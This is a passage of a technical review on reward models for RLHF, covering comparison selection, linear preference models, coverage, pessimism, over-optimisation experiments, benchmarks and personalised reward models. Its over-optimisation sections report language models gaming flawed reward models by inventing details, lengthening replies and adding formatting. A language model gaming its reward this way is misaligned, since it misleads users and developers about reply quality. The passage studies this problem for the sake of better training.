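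Random questions do much worse than carefully chosen ones. With ten dimensions, asking about a random half of all pairs has at most about a 1 in 1,000 chance of determining the full ranking. But a full ranking requires getting every pair right, including near-ties. If a weighted sum of d features is fitted to m random noise-free comparisons, the share of pairs it misranks shrinks roughly like d/m. With ten features, a few thousand random comparisons would therefore leave well under 5% of pairs wrong. A developer who only needs a reward model to be right most of the time has less to gain from choosing questions carefully.

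### Choosing comparisons for language models

Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair with the largest value of √(vᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹v), where the score gap is most uncertain. Zhao and Jun object that this can waste questions on pairs whose order is already clear, such as one with an estimated gap of 3 points, give or take 2. A pair with a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5, is a better choice. Their method picks the pair whose margin of error exceeds its estimated gap by the most. In one example, each pair differs in only one of d features, and every feature has weight 1 except one, which has a small weight ε. Asking about the most uncertain pair then takes on the order of d/ε² comparisons, while their method takes on the order of d + 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 10,000 and 200.

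The gains on real data were smaller. Zhao and Jun fitted weights to fixed embeddings from Google's Gemma 2, using human preferences from a public Anthropic dataset and averaging over 50 runs. Their method predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four other methods. They also used the fitted scores to pick the best of eight new replies. Its picks scored higher on average under two larger reward models, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

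Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found it better to select pairs of replies with a large predicted gap in score. For each prompt, they collected replies from 30 language models, estimated the scores and their uncertainty with a group of small networks, and had a language model judge the selected pair. Language models trained directly on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models benefited less, needing about 40,000 pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection.

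With all the pairs, the best of the new methods raised a reward model's score on the benchmark RewardBench 2 from 0.29 to 0.63, against 0.57 for random pairs. Two established methods designed to find the best replies reached only 0.51 and 0.52, because they kept comparing strong replies with each other. Another method always paired a reply from a large Qwen model with one from a small Qwen model. It gave the best results for training language models directly, but its reward model scored only 0.39. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the low score to a lack of diversity. A possible reason, based on the linear model, is that pairs that always differ in the same way determine the weights in few directions.

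Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They also preferred pairs with large predicted gaps, after choosing the prompts on which the model was least certain what to write. Compared with random selection, this didn't meaningfully increase how often judges preferred the trained model's replies, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did help prevent occasional collapses in one small model's general abilities. Oh and colleagues took all their replies from the model in training, while Melikidze and colleagues drew on 30 models of very different quality, so Oh and colleagues may have had fewer large gaps to find. They also tested only one selection method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Language models and reward models supplied the training labels in both projects, so the results may not carry over to human raters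 whose judgements are inconsistent.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) found that choosing uncertain pairs for people to judge helps less as the amount of data grows. Developers who have few labels and need expensive experts, such as doctors judging medical advice, therefore benefit most.

### Reward models built on pretrained networks

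In most reward models, training changes the embedding as well as the weights, so the bound from Zhu and colleagues doesn't apply directly. The network also outputs a single score, and *RewardUQ* (2026) criticises the standard method for ignoring the uncertainty that comes from a finite set of comparisons.

*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) models how such a network generalises using a graph in which every possible response is a node. Some links come from pretraining and connect responses whose scores are correlated before anyone has judged them, for instance because they mean nearly the same thing. The other links come from human comparisons. To predict how Bob would rank two new replies, we follow a path between them. If one paraphrases a reply he has judged and the other paraphrases the reply he compared it with, the path consists of a similarity link, a comparison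 link and another similarity link. Each link adds uncertainty, and the prediction is as uncertain as the least uncertain path between the two replies.

The average uncertainty over all pairs depends on how well similarity alone links the responses. Suppose we divide the responses into M groups of roughly equal size, chosen to minimise the uncertainty between members of the same group. Let F(M) be the uncertainty that remains within groups, and let I = F(1). Qiu and colleagues compare two ways of collecting n comparisons. In the usual method, the language model writes each response independently. In the other, the responses form a tree, sharing an opening before they branch, and they may branch again. For the driver, the shared opening "Most people fail at least once" might continue with "so book another test today" or "so take a week off first".

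| How F falls, and the uncertainty of the similarity links | Independent replies | Tree of replies |
|---|---|---|
| F ∼ I · M^(−α); stays above a fixed level | I(log n)^(1+α) / (n^α log log n) | I(log n)^(2α) / n^α |
| F ∼ I · M^(−α); shrinks to zero | I^(2/(2+α)) / n^(α/(2+α)) | The same, times (log n)^(2α/(2+α)) |
| F ∼ I · (log M)^(−α); either case | I(log n)^(−α) | I(log n)^(−α) |

These are upper bounds up to a constant factor, with α between 0 and 1 in the first row. With α = 0.5 in the first row, quadrupling the number of comparisons roughly halves the uncertainty, ignoring logarithms. With α = 1 in the last row, halving it takes an increase from 1,000 comparisons to a million. So how fast a reward model improves depends heavily on the similarities that pretraining provides. The derivation assumes that the trained network combines all the links perfectly, and real training may do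 worse.

Trees have the advantage only in the first row, which Qiu and colleagues interpret as varied tasks with limited data. Even there, the advantage is small at realistic dataset sizes. With 20,000 comparisons, and ignoring constants, the bound for trees is better by a factor of about 1.4 if α = 0.5, but worse by a factor of nearly 2 if α = 0.9.

Qiu and colleagues built tree-structured and ordinary datasets of about 20,000 pairs each for three tasks, trained a reward model on each dataset, and then trained language models against the reward models. GPT-4 preferred replies from the models trained with tree-structured data in 74% of cases for conversation, 63% for school mathematics and 58% for summarising dialogues, an average of 65%. GPT-4 had also labelled the training pairs, and for pairs from a tree, its instructions presented the shared opening as part of the context so that it would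 focus on the rest. The better results may therefore come partly from more careful labels rather than from the structure of the data.

A linear model offers another possible explanation. Features that two replies share contribute little to the difference between them, so comparing the replies isolates the features on which they differ. The choice of training pairs can matter more than who labelled them. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, fitted a small scoring layer on top of a frozen network. The layer learned more from pairs collected automatically, without human labels, than from the same number of pairs from a curated preference dataset.

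### Whether preferences are linear in embeddings

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility for a text is a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. They base this on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts as directions in the embedding space. If "sympathetic" is a direction, a person who likes sympathy can have a positive weight along it. They also assume that, for any direction, someone can find a prompt and two responses that differ in approximately that direction, so that any feature can be varied. Simple weights on frozen embeddings have worked well in experiments such as Zhao and Jun's, which is evidence that the first assumption is useful, but not that it holds exactly.

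The last step of a standard reward model is a weighted sum of the embedding's features. If training can change those features, almost any preference can be written as such a sum. With a fixed embedding, linearity is a real restriction, and people's preferences can violate it in several ways.

For example, when Alice ranks the replies to the panicking presenter, she prefers B, which has three pieces of advice, to C, which is longer and has many more. If she also prefers three pieces of advice to none, no single weight on the amount of advice can fit both preferences, but an ideal point φ₀ can. If she likes replies less the further their features φ are from φ₀, we can write her score as −‖φ − φ₀‖², which equals 2φ₀·φ − ‖φ‖² plus a constant. This is still a weighted sum if we add ‖φ‖² to the features.

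Carrying a judgement over is harder when changing one word reverses it. Suppose patients should take one medicine with food and another without. If the features record only which medicine the prompt mentions and whether the reply recommends food, the first case requires a positive weight on food and the second a negative one. No weights fit both, however many comparisons the developers collect. A feature for the combination of medicine and advice would solve the problem, as would one for "the instruction is correct". The embedding must already contain such a feature, so the pretrained model must consistently encode the right answer.

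Even if the feature exists, it may be faint. The score gap between two texts can't exceed the length of the weight vector multiplied by the distance between their embeddings. If "with food" and "without food" are 0.05 apart, a gap of 3 points requires a weight vector of length 60 or more. Weights that large also allow huge score gaps between other texts, and they make the bound from Zhu and colleagues useless, because 1/γ² is about 10^52 when features have length up to 1. If the texts were 0.5 apart, a length of 6 would be enough. A Gaussian process with a smooth kernel has the same difficulty with very close texts. Halpern and colleagues discuss a proposal that near-identical replies should get nearly equal scores. That suits paraphrases, but it would be dangerous here unless the similarity measure places the two instructions far apart.

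Pooling many people's choices adds another problem. Ge and colleagues cite a result that a linear reward model can then rank one reply below another even though every rater prefers the first.

Average accuracy on held-out comparisons may not reveal any of these failures. Two replies that a language model writes to the same prompt seldom differ by a single decisive word, so such pairs are rare in both the training data and the test. Developers can write these pairs themselves, for example by changing "with" to "without" in a correct reply, and check that the score falls.

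## Predictions for texts unlike those compared

Developers can write such test pairs only for mistakes they anticipate. Training a language model against a reward model also changes the language model's replies, so the reward model soon has to score replies unlike any that raters compared. Coverage is how well the compared replies represent the replies that the estimated ranking will be used on. If coverage is poor, a reward model can correctly rank nearly all new pairs from the original source and still be wrong about the replies that developers use it to select.

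### How selection finds errors

Suppose that 2.5% of a language model's replies to the panicking presenter cite a study that doesn't exist. Alice would rank these replies below all the others, but the reward model ranks them above all the others. Its ranking otherwise matches hers. On a random pair, the reward model is wrong only if exactly one of the two replies cites such a study, which happens 2 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 4.9% of the time, so its held-out accuracy is about 95%.

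Now a developer has the language model write n replies and keeps the one with the highest score. She ends up with a bad reply whenever at least one of the n cites an invented study:

| Replies written | Chance of keeping a bad one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 22% |
| 100 | 92% |
| 500 | more than 99.99% |

With higher accuracy, the failure still occurs once the developer selects from enough replies. If one reply in 10,000 had the flaw, accuracy would be 99.98%, but the reply ranked highest out of 50,000 would still be a bad one 99% of the time. Low error on the original source therefore doesn't guarantee good choices unless something limits how strongly the developer selects.

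Purely random errors do much less damage. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses a case where the estimated score is the true score plus independent noise. If the true score and the noise are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly. The reply with the highest of 500 estimated scores then has an estimated score of about 4.3 and a true score of about 2.1, on average. The estimate is too high because selection favours overestimated replies. But the chosen reply is still far better than a typical one, whose score is 0, and choosing from more replies would improve it further. The true score would fall only if the errors were larger or more systematic than this, as with the invented studies.

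The effect of selection also depends on whether the overestimated replies are rare. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example with exact probabilities. When the score overestimates rare, bad replies, selection first raises the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10. When the reply it overestimates most is one the model already writes often, the true reward falls from the start.

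### Measuring coverage

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by how much more likely a new model π makes its replies than the starting model did. The coverage coefficient is

C = the average of π(y)/π_base(y) over the replies y that π writes.

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the new model writes only replies of a kind that made up 1% of the starting model's output, in the same proportions as before, C is 100. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's replies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

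average error on the new model's replies ≤ √(C · ε²).

The error can be this large because all of it may fall on that 1%. With scores from 0 to 1 and a typical error ε of 0.05, the reward model could be wrong by 0.5 on every reply that the new model writes. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of choosing replies, there are cases in which its replies score at least ¼√(C · ε²) worse than those of the model it is meant to match.

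Picking the best of n replies has a coefficient of about n/2. With n = 500, the error on the chosen replies can therefore be about 16 times the typical error. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, Huang and colleagues bound the shortfall of this method by

C/n + √(n · ε²),

where C now belongs to the model that the developer wants to match. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good reply. The second rises, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a badly overestimated one. With C = 100 and ε = 0.001, the best choice of n is about 3,400, which gives a shortfall of around 0.09, compared with about 0.01 for the best possible method.

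Comparisons reveal only differences in score, so coverage needs a slightly different definition for preference data. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) defines a coefficient using every reward function that the developer might fit. For each function, it divides the average error in the score gap between the new model's replies and some baseline replies by the typical error in the score gaps between compared replies. The coefficient is the largest of these ratios. Shared features can keep it small, because in a linear model comparisons of short replies also cover long ones. Even so, *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) concludes that the coefficient probably becomes very large in realistic settings, and that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough to find the best language model.

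### Pessimism where data are thin

Zhu and colleagues give an error bound for linear reward models that shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but they also show that a small bound isn't enough for choosing replies. They construct cases in which the reply with the highest fitted score is, on average, at least 0.1 worse than the best one, however many comparisons the data contain. The bound measures error on the compared pairs, so a reply that hardly ever appears in them barely affects it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) illustrates how an option with very few samples can look best by chance, even when there is plenty of data on a better one.

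Pessimism corrects for this by lowering scores where there are few data. Suppose A has an estimated score of 2.0, give or take 0.3, while the unusual reply E has 2.5, give or take 2. Subtracting the margins leaves 1.7 for A and 0.5 for E, so a pessimistic developer picks A. Zhu and colleagues prove that, if the data cover good replies well enough, the loss from pessimistic choices shrinks like √(d/n) with n comparisons and d features. According to *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), a pessimistic method needs data that cover one good language model, whereas a method that uses the scores unadjusted typically needs data that cover all the models it could produce. However, E may be better than A, and a pessimistic developer won't find out unless she collects more comparisons.

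RLHF's usual penalty for drifting from the starting model gives weak protection against overestimated scores, though it resembles a form of pessimism. A reply's probability grows exponentially with its score, so when the penalty's weight β is 1, overestimating a reply's score by 9 points makes that reply about 8,100 times as likely relative to the others. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the harm from a wrong score grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

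Huang and colleagues propose making a reply's probability grow in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, and dropping replies below the threshold. A reply 10 points above the threshold gains only ten times as much as a reply 1 point above it. They prove that the method's shortfall is within a constant factor of the smallest possible, and that its guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. On school mathematics problems, as n grew, picking the best of n first raised accuracy and then lowered it, while accuracy under their method levelled off. But to set the strength of the pessimism correctly, a developer would need to know C and ε, which are usually unknown.

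### Experiments on over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when training raises the estimated score but the true score stops improving or falls. Measuring it with human raters would take a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a large reward model, the "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They used each smaller model either to select among a language model's replies or to train the language model, and scored the resulting replies with the gold model.

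The estimated score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curves, Gao and colleagues measured the distance d between the new language model and the original one as the square root of their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of how much more likely they have become. The gold score followed

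- d(α − βd) for picking the best of n replies, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose its form from experiments with up to 1,000 replies per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early. Because independent normal noise would never make the gold score fall, the fall is evidence of other kinds of error.

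*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in language models trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the true score.

With newer models, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that the gold score levelled off instead of clearly falling. They used reinforcement learning to train language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families, and averaged two larger reward models to get the gold score. After 600 steps, between 41% and 66% of the rise in estimated score was not matched by a rise in the gold score, but the gold score had dropped by at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. They attribute the plateau to the KL penalty.

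Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined how the highest achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons, M. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, varied M from 600 to 300,000, and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. The highest score followed a + b√(log M), where a and b are constants. This formula fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M, though log M fitted almost as well. Under the formula, increasing M from 600 to about 10,000 gives half the improvement of increasing it from 600 to 300,000. A further gain equal to that half would require about 15 million comparisons. The derivation assumes that the scores of different replies are independent, which leaves out extrapolation between similar texts, so the formula's fit to real reward models is mainly an empirical finding.

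A gold model may share errors with the reward models being tested, in which case these experiments would understate the problem. Tasks with checkable answers avoid this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used reward models to select from up to 32 answers by the same language model. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models selected correct answers less often as the number of candidates grew.

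### Features that stand in for quality

As the example of tips and length showed, comparisons can't show which of two features raters want if the features always vary together. A reward model that relies on length will still do well on held-out pairs, where longer replies also have more tips. But once training starts to produce replies that are longer without being more useful, the model will score them too highly.

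For example, Wang and colleagues trained one reward model from Qwen and one from Llama on pairs from the same pool, adjusting the amount of data so that both ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. They then trained language models against each reward model and asked them ordinary factual questions, as well as questions about 300 studies, towns, laws and other things that don't exist.

| Language model | Invented details about nonexistent things | Left factual questions unanswered |
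|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 83% | 10% |
| Llama, before training | 95% | 21% |
| Qwen, trained with Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Llama, trained with Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained with Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, trained with Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident details, whether or not they were true. Training with the Llama reward model produced replies that explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Held-out accuracy did not reveal this difference. It may come from pretraining or from the amount of data, since the Qwen model needed only 3,000 pairs to match the Llama model's accuracy.

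Wang and colleagues stripped the formatting from replies and scored them again to measure how much of the unbacked gain came from formatting. It accounted for 35% of the gain when both the language model and the reward model were from Qwen, but at most 4% with the Llama reward model. They also associated 14% to 30% of the gain with length, although this estimate is correlational and overlaps with formatting. With one pair of models, the average reply grew from 218 to 847 tokens. Length is an easy feature for models to learn, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that smaller models extrapolate from it more strongly.

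By contrast, both reward models gave about the same score to replies that accepted a user's wrong suggestion as to replies that didn't, while the gold score was 0.4 to 1.4 standard deviations lower for those that accepted it. Training didn't make the language models noticeably more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Training leaves a fault in place if the reward model scores replies with and without it equally, and amplifies it only if replies with the fault score higher. The result could be worse with data from raters who tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

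Wang and colleagues studied three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3). They found that the share of replies with structured formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during training on preferences, then stayed flat during training on tasks with checkable answers. This shows that preference training changes features such as formatting in practice. The rise isn't necessarily an error, because many people like lists and headings.

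### Testing reward models

Benchmarks for reward models use prompts with replies of known quality to measure how often a model gives the best reply the highest score. RewardBench (2024) has 2,985 prompts with two replies each. Preference Proxy Evaluations, by Frick and colleagues, combines 16,038 votes by chatbot users with 2,555 prompts that have checkable answers. When it was published, the best reward model chose the correct answer over an incorrect one in 69% of pairs. A baseline that favours longer answers scored 46%, slightly worse than guessing. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is harder than the original, and researchers were still using it in 2026.

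These scores matter only if they predict how well a language model will perform when optimized with the reward model. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) tested this with ten reward models, each trained with a different share of its labels flipped, and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. The rank correlation between accuracy and the quality of the results was 0.75 for picking the best of n replies and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but reward models with similar accuracy sometimes led to very different results.

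Benchmark scores are less predictive of training results among good reward models. Frick and colleagues report that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse language models after training. *RewardBench 2* reports that its scores help identify weak reward models, but that reinforcement learning gave similarly good results with any reward model that scored between 49.8 and 68.5.

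A narrow range of quality among reward models can't fully explain the weak predictions. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, chose 13 reward models with widely varying scores on RewardBench 2 and trained four language models with each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement in the gold score stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

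Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy predicts poorly because it counts every misranking equally. If a reward model misscores a bad reply but still puts it below the language model's current average, training generally won't make that reply more likely. Some errors even help training. Suppose that an excellent reply deserves a score of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the language model writes the mediocre reply much more often than the excellent one. Training on the correct scores can get stuck on the mediocre reply for a long time, while wrongly scoring it −1 lets training reach the excellent one sooner. A measure that ignores misrankings of below-average replies usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, but its correlations with those results also stayed below 0.4.

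They also prove that errors on improbable replies have little effect on reinforcement learning, provided those replies are exponentially rarer the longer training lasts. With enough training or selection, rare errors do matter, so this result is consistent with the example of the invented studies.

Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted results better when each test prompt had more replies, even with the same total number of annotations. For reinforcement learning, the most useful test pairs compared a top-ranked reply with a middling one. This makes sense because strong training produces replies near the top of the ranking, where ordinary test sets have few examples.

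### More data and combined scores

More comparisons help. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 replies, the unbacked share of the gain fell from 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs to 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. Aouad and colleagues' law suggests that each further gain will take more data than the last. They enlarged their dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so their results apply to a wider range of prompts and not only to more comparisons on the same ones.

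An ensemble combines several reward models, for example by taking their average or lowest score. This removes errors that the members don't share, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives a theoretical case for using ensembles. An ensemble can't help if every member scores replies with invented studies too highly. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) also learned how much weight to give each member. They trained small models on preferences about helpfulness, then used them to label pairs that tested harmlessness. A larger model that learned to weight the small models' labels did 33% better than the best alternative method.

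Wang and colleagues compared several remedies in reinforcement learning. In some runs, they checked a share of the replies during training by replacing the estimated score with the gold score and subtracting a penalty if the estimate had been much too high. They made the penalty smaller when checks were more frequent. Judges from another model family then compared the final replies with those of the starting model:

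| Remedy | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Penalty for length | 60.4% |
| Lower score of two reward models | 61.4% |
| Random checks on 2% of replies | 67.2% |
| Random checks on 5% of replies | 70.8% |
| Random checks on 20% of replies | 71.4% |
| Checks where two reward models disagreed | 73.1% |

The length penalty and the ensemble both made the replies worse than doing nothing. With the ensemble, replies also grew to 728 tokens on average, even though it took the lower score. Checks helped, and frequent mild ones helped more than rare severe ones.

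However, the checks took many judgements. Each run produced about 307,000 replies, so checking 20% of them required about 61,000 gold scores, and the targeted checks took about 25,000. The reward model had learned from only 3,000 pairs. A developer using human raters could put the same effort into a better reward model. Raters would also have to give absolute scores for the checks, which is harder than choosing between two replies.

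Fresh judgements of the language model's latest replies can also be used to retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updates restored the reward model's agreement with an expert model's scores. But when the reward model learned only from those scores, over-optimisation returned within 200 training steps of every update.

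### Reward models that give reasons

Some newer reward models write out an assessment before they score a reply. In principle, this lets them check facts or apply stated criteria instead of relying on length or tone. The judging instructions affect accuracy. In Frick and colleagues' tests, Claude 3.5 picked the correct answer 68% of the time with one benchmark's instructions and 59% with another's.

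Common methods of training such models on human choices reward the model whenever its verdict matches the rater's. Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, found that these methods were often unstable and frequently did worse than an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model. Feng and colleagues instead fit the Bradley–Terry probability averaged over the assessments the model might write, which gives more weight to pairs the model currently gets wrong. Their method consistently did better than the earlier ones on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, instruction following and mathematics.

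A model that picks the better of two replies can be right for bad reasons, because even a guess is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' assessments with critiques written by people. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed reasons for 26% of its correct verdicts, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 34%, and one model with 7 billion parameters for 44%. Two smaller models gave more accurate verdicts after being rewarded for matching the human critiques as well as the verdicts.

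Unlike a bare comparison, a written critique identifies which feature led to the choice. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, reward models that learned from both written feedback and scores held up much better during training than those that learned from scores alone. However, the feedback came from an expert language model, and Wu's experiment with swapped responses suggests that people's explanations may be less reliable.

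## Using other people's judgements to fill in one person's ranking

Most reward models pool many people's comparisons, so they predict the choices of an average rater. To predict Alice's choices, a developer could train a separate reward model on her comparisons alone, but she will have made too few. *EXACT* (2026) reports that PRISM, a public dataset that records who made each judgement, has about 20 comparisons per person. If a reward model is a weighted sum of 2,000 features, 20 comparisons give no information about her weights in at least 1,980 independent directions. The personal reward models that *EXACT* tested on PRISM, each trained on one user's comparisons, were right 50% to 59% of the time, depending on the underlying language model, compared with 50% for guessing.

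Other people's judgements can make up for this shortage if tastes follow patterns.

### Two types of rater

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater. Terse raters pick the more concise of two replies 90% of the time, and expansive raters pick it 20% of the time. Before Fay, a new rater, has answered anything, the chance that she picks the concise reply is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 55%. She then picks a concise reply. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is terse is now

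0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 82%,

and the chance that she picks the concise reply next time is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.2 = 77%. A second concise choice would raise this to 87%, while a choice of the longer reply would lower it to 45%.

Without any answers from a person, the best guess about their next choice is right 55% of the time. This rises to 75% after one answer, and would be 85% if we knew everyone's type. If all raters had the same tastes, knowing who was answering wouldn't help.

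Fay's choice also affects predictions about other qualities. Suppose terse raters pick the blunter of two replies 80% of the time and expansive raters 30% of the time. Her one concise choice raises the chance that she picks the blunter reply from 55% to 71%, even though she has never compared replies that differ in bluntness. If a taste for brevity and a taste for bluntness were unrelated in the population, the chance would stay at 55%.

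The developer has to learn the types from data. If each rater gives one answer, she sees only that 55% of choices are concise, which would also happen if all raters were alike. If each rater gives two answers, she can tell the difference, because raters of these two types give the same answer twice 75% of the time, while identical raters would do so only 50.5% of the time. If there are exactly two types, three answers each from enough raters determine how often each type chooses the concise response and what share of raters belongs to each type.

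### Shared features and personal weights

Few people fit a type exactly. A factor model instead gives each rater a short list of weights over features that the developer learns from everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, independently proposed this design for reward models. Rater h gives response y to prompt x the score

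r_h(x, y) = w_h1 φ₁(x, y) + … + w_hd φ_d(x, y),

where the features φ are the same for everyone and only the weights w_h are personal.

Bose and colleagues take the idea from collaborative ranking, which predicts a person's ranking of many items from many people's comparisons. The scores form a table with a row for each rater and a column for each text. The factor model assumes that this table is the product of a table of personal weights and a table of text features. With 1,000 raters, 1,000 texts and five features, 10,000 numbers determine a million scores. The model computes each text's features from its embedding, as other reward models do.

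Training adjusts the features and everyone's weights together. Bose and colleagues minimise the logistic loss on all comparisons, using each rater's own score gaps. They average the loss within each rater first, so that someone with 50 comparisons counts no more than someone with ten. Training doesn't determine the features uniquely. Doubling a feature and halving everyone's weight on it leaves every score unchanged, and so does replacing two features with their sum and difference and adjusting the weights to match. A learned feature therefore need not correspond to a recognisable quality such as brevity.

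For a new rater, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the d weights to her answers, which is an ordinary logistic regression. A linear model's error depends roughly on the ratio of weights to comparisons, so if five shared features capture people's tastes, 30 answers from Fay give about the same accuracy as 12,000 answers would with 2,000 features.

With very few answers, even five weights are uncertain, and a common remedy is to pull each estimate towards the population average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses the standard formula

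estimate = ω · (own estimate) + (1 − ω) · (average), with ω = τ²/(τ² + V).

Here τ² is the variance of the true values between people, and V is the variance of the person's own estimate due to limited data. Suppose the average weight on brevity is 0.5, τ² is 1, and the estimate from Fay's answers alone is 3, with V = 4. Then ω is 0.2 and the combined estimate is 1.0. With four times as many answers and the same estimate of 3, V would fall to about 1 and the combined estimate would rise to 1.75.

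Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, compute a probability distribution over a person's weights, which also shows how uncertain the weights remain after the person's answers. In simulations that matched the method's assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true weight 88.9% of the time after ten comparisons and 89.2% after 25. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) uses the remaining uncertainty to choose the next question for a new user.

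### What other raters cannot supply

If every rater cared about something different, the model would need as many features as raters. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features may in effect become a separate reward model for each rater. It would then have to infer Fay's ranking from her own 20 comparisons alone.

A milder version of the problem arises when one person has a taste that nobody in the training data shares. Suppose Fay can't stand sports metaphors, and the learned features don't distinguish replies that use them from replies that don't. Unless the developer retrains the features, no weights can represent her dislike, however many answers she gives.

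A larger sample of raters makes such gaps less likely. Barreto and colleagues derive a bound that shows why collecting more comparisons from the same people isn't a substitute. With m raters who each make n comparisons, a given model's average loss on the data differs from its average loss over the whole population by at most

(1/(3m)) · [ g + √( g² + 18gm(W/n + A) ) ], with g = ln(2/δ),

with probability at least 1 − δ. W measures how much the loss varies among one rater's comparisons, and A how much the average loss varies between raters. A larger n reduces only the W term. Suppose W is 0.04, A is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and the developer can afford 10,000 comparisons. The bound is 0.043 with 100 raters, 0.011 with 1,000 and 0.006 with 10,000.

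The bound is lowest with one comparison per rater, but data collected that way would be poor for training a personal model. The bound measures how closely the loss on the data matches the true loss, not whether the data shows how people differ. In the two-type example, the types could not have been identified from one answer per rater.

### Latent variables and stated characteristics

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues proposed in 2024, replaces the personal weights with a latent variable, a list of numbers that represents a rater's tastes. One network takes the rater's past comparisons and outputs the list, and another uses the list to score texts. The score can depend on the list in any way, not just as a weighted sum, and nothing has to be fitted for a new rater. But the first network has to learn to infer tastes from comparisons, and Bose and colleagues argue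 that such methods need a lot of data from each person and generalise poorly to new people. Barreto and colleagues tried to reproduce one of Poddar and colleagues' tests, which covered only raters already in the training data. Barreto and colleagues' factor model was right 61.6% of the time, against a reported 61.5% for the latent-variable model.

Both approaches need at least a few judgements from the person. The individual preference model that Conitzer and colleagues propose does not. It predicts a rating from the prompt, the possible responses, the response in question and a list of the rater's characteristics. A developer could use it to simulate ratings from a representative sample of a population, including people who have never judged anything. Conitzer and colleagues expect the predictions to hold only if the raters, prompts and responses come from the same distribution as the training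 data. Without the list of characteristics, the model is an ordinary reward model, so its value depends on how much those characteristics reveal about a person's tastes. (A developer can also give a language model a person's own words instead.)

### Virtual democracy

Having too little data from each person was already a problem for virtual democracy, which uses predicted preferences as votes, before reward models became common. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used data from Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The dataset had 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each.

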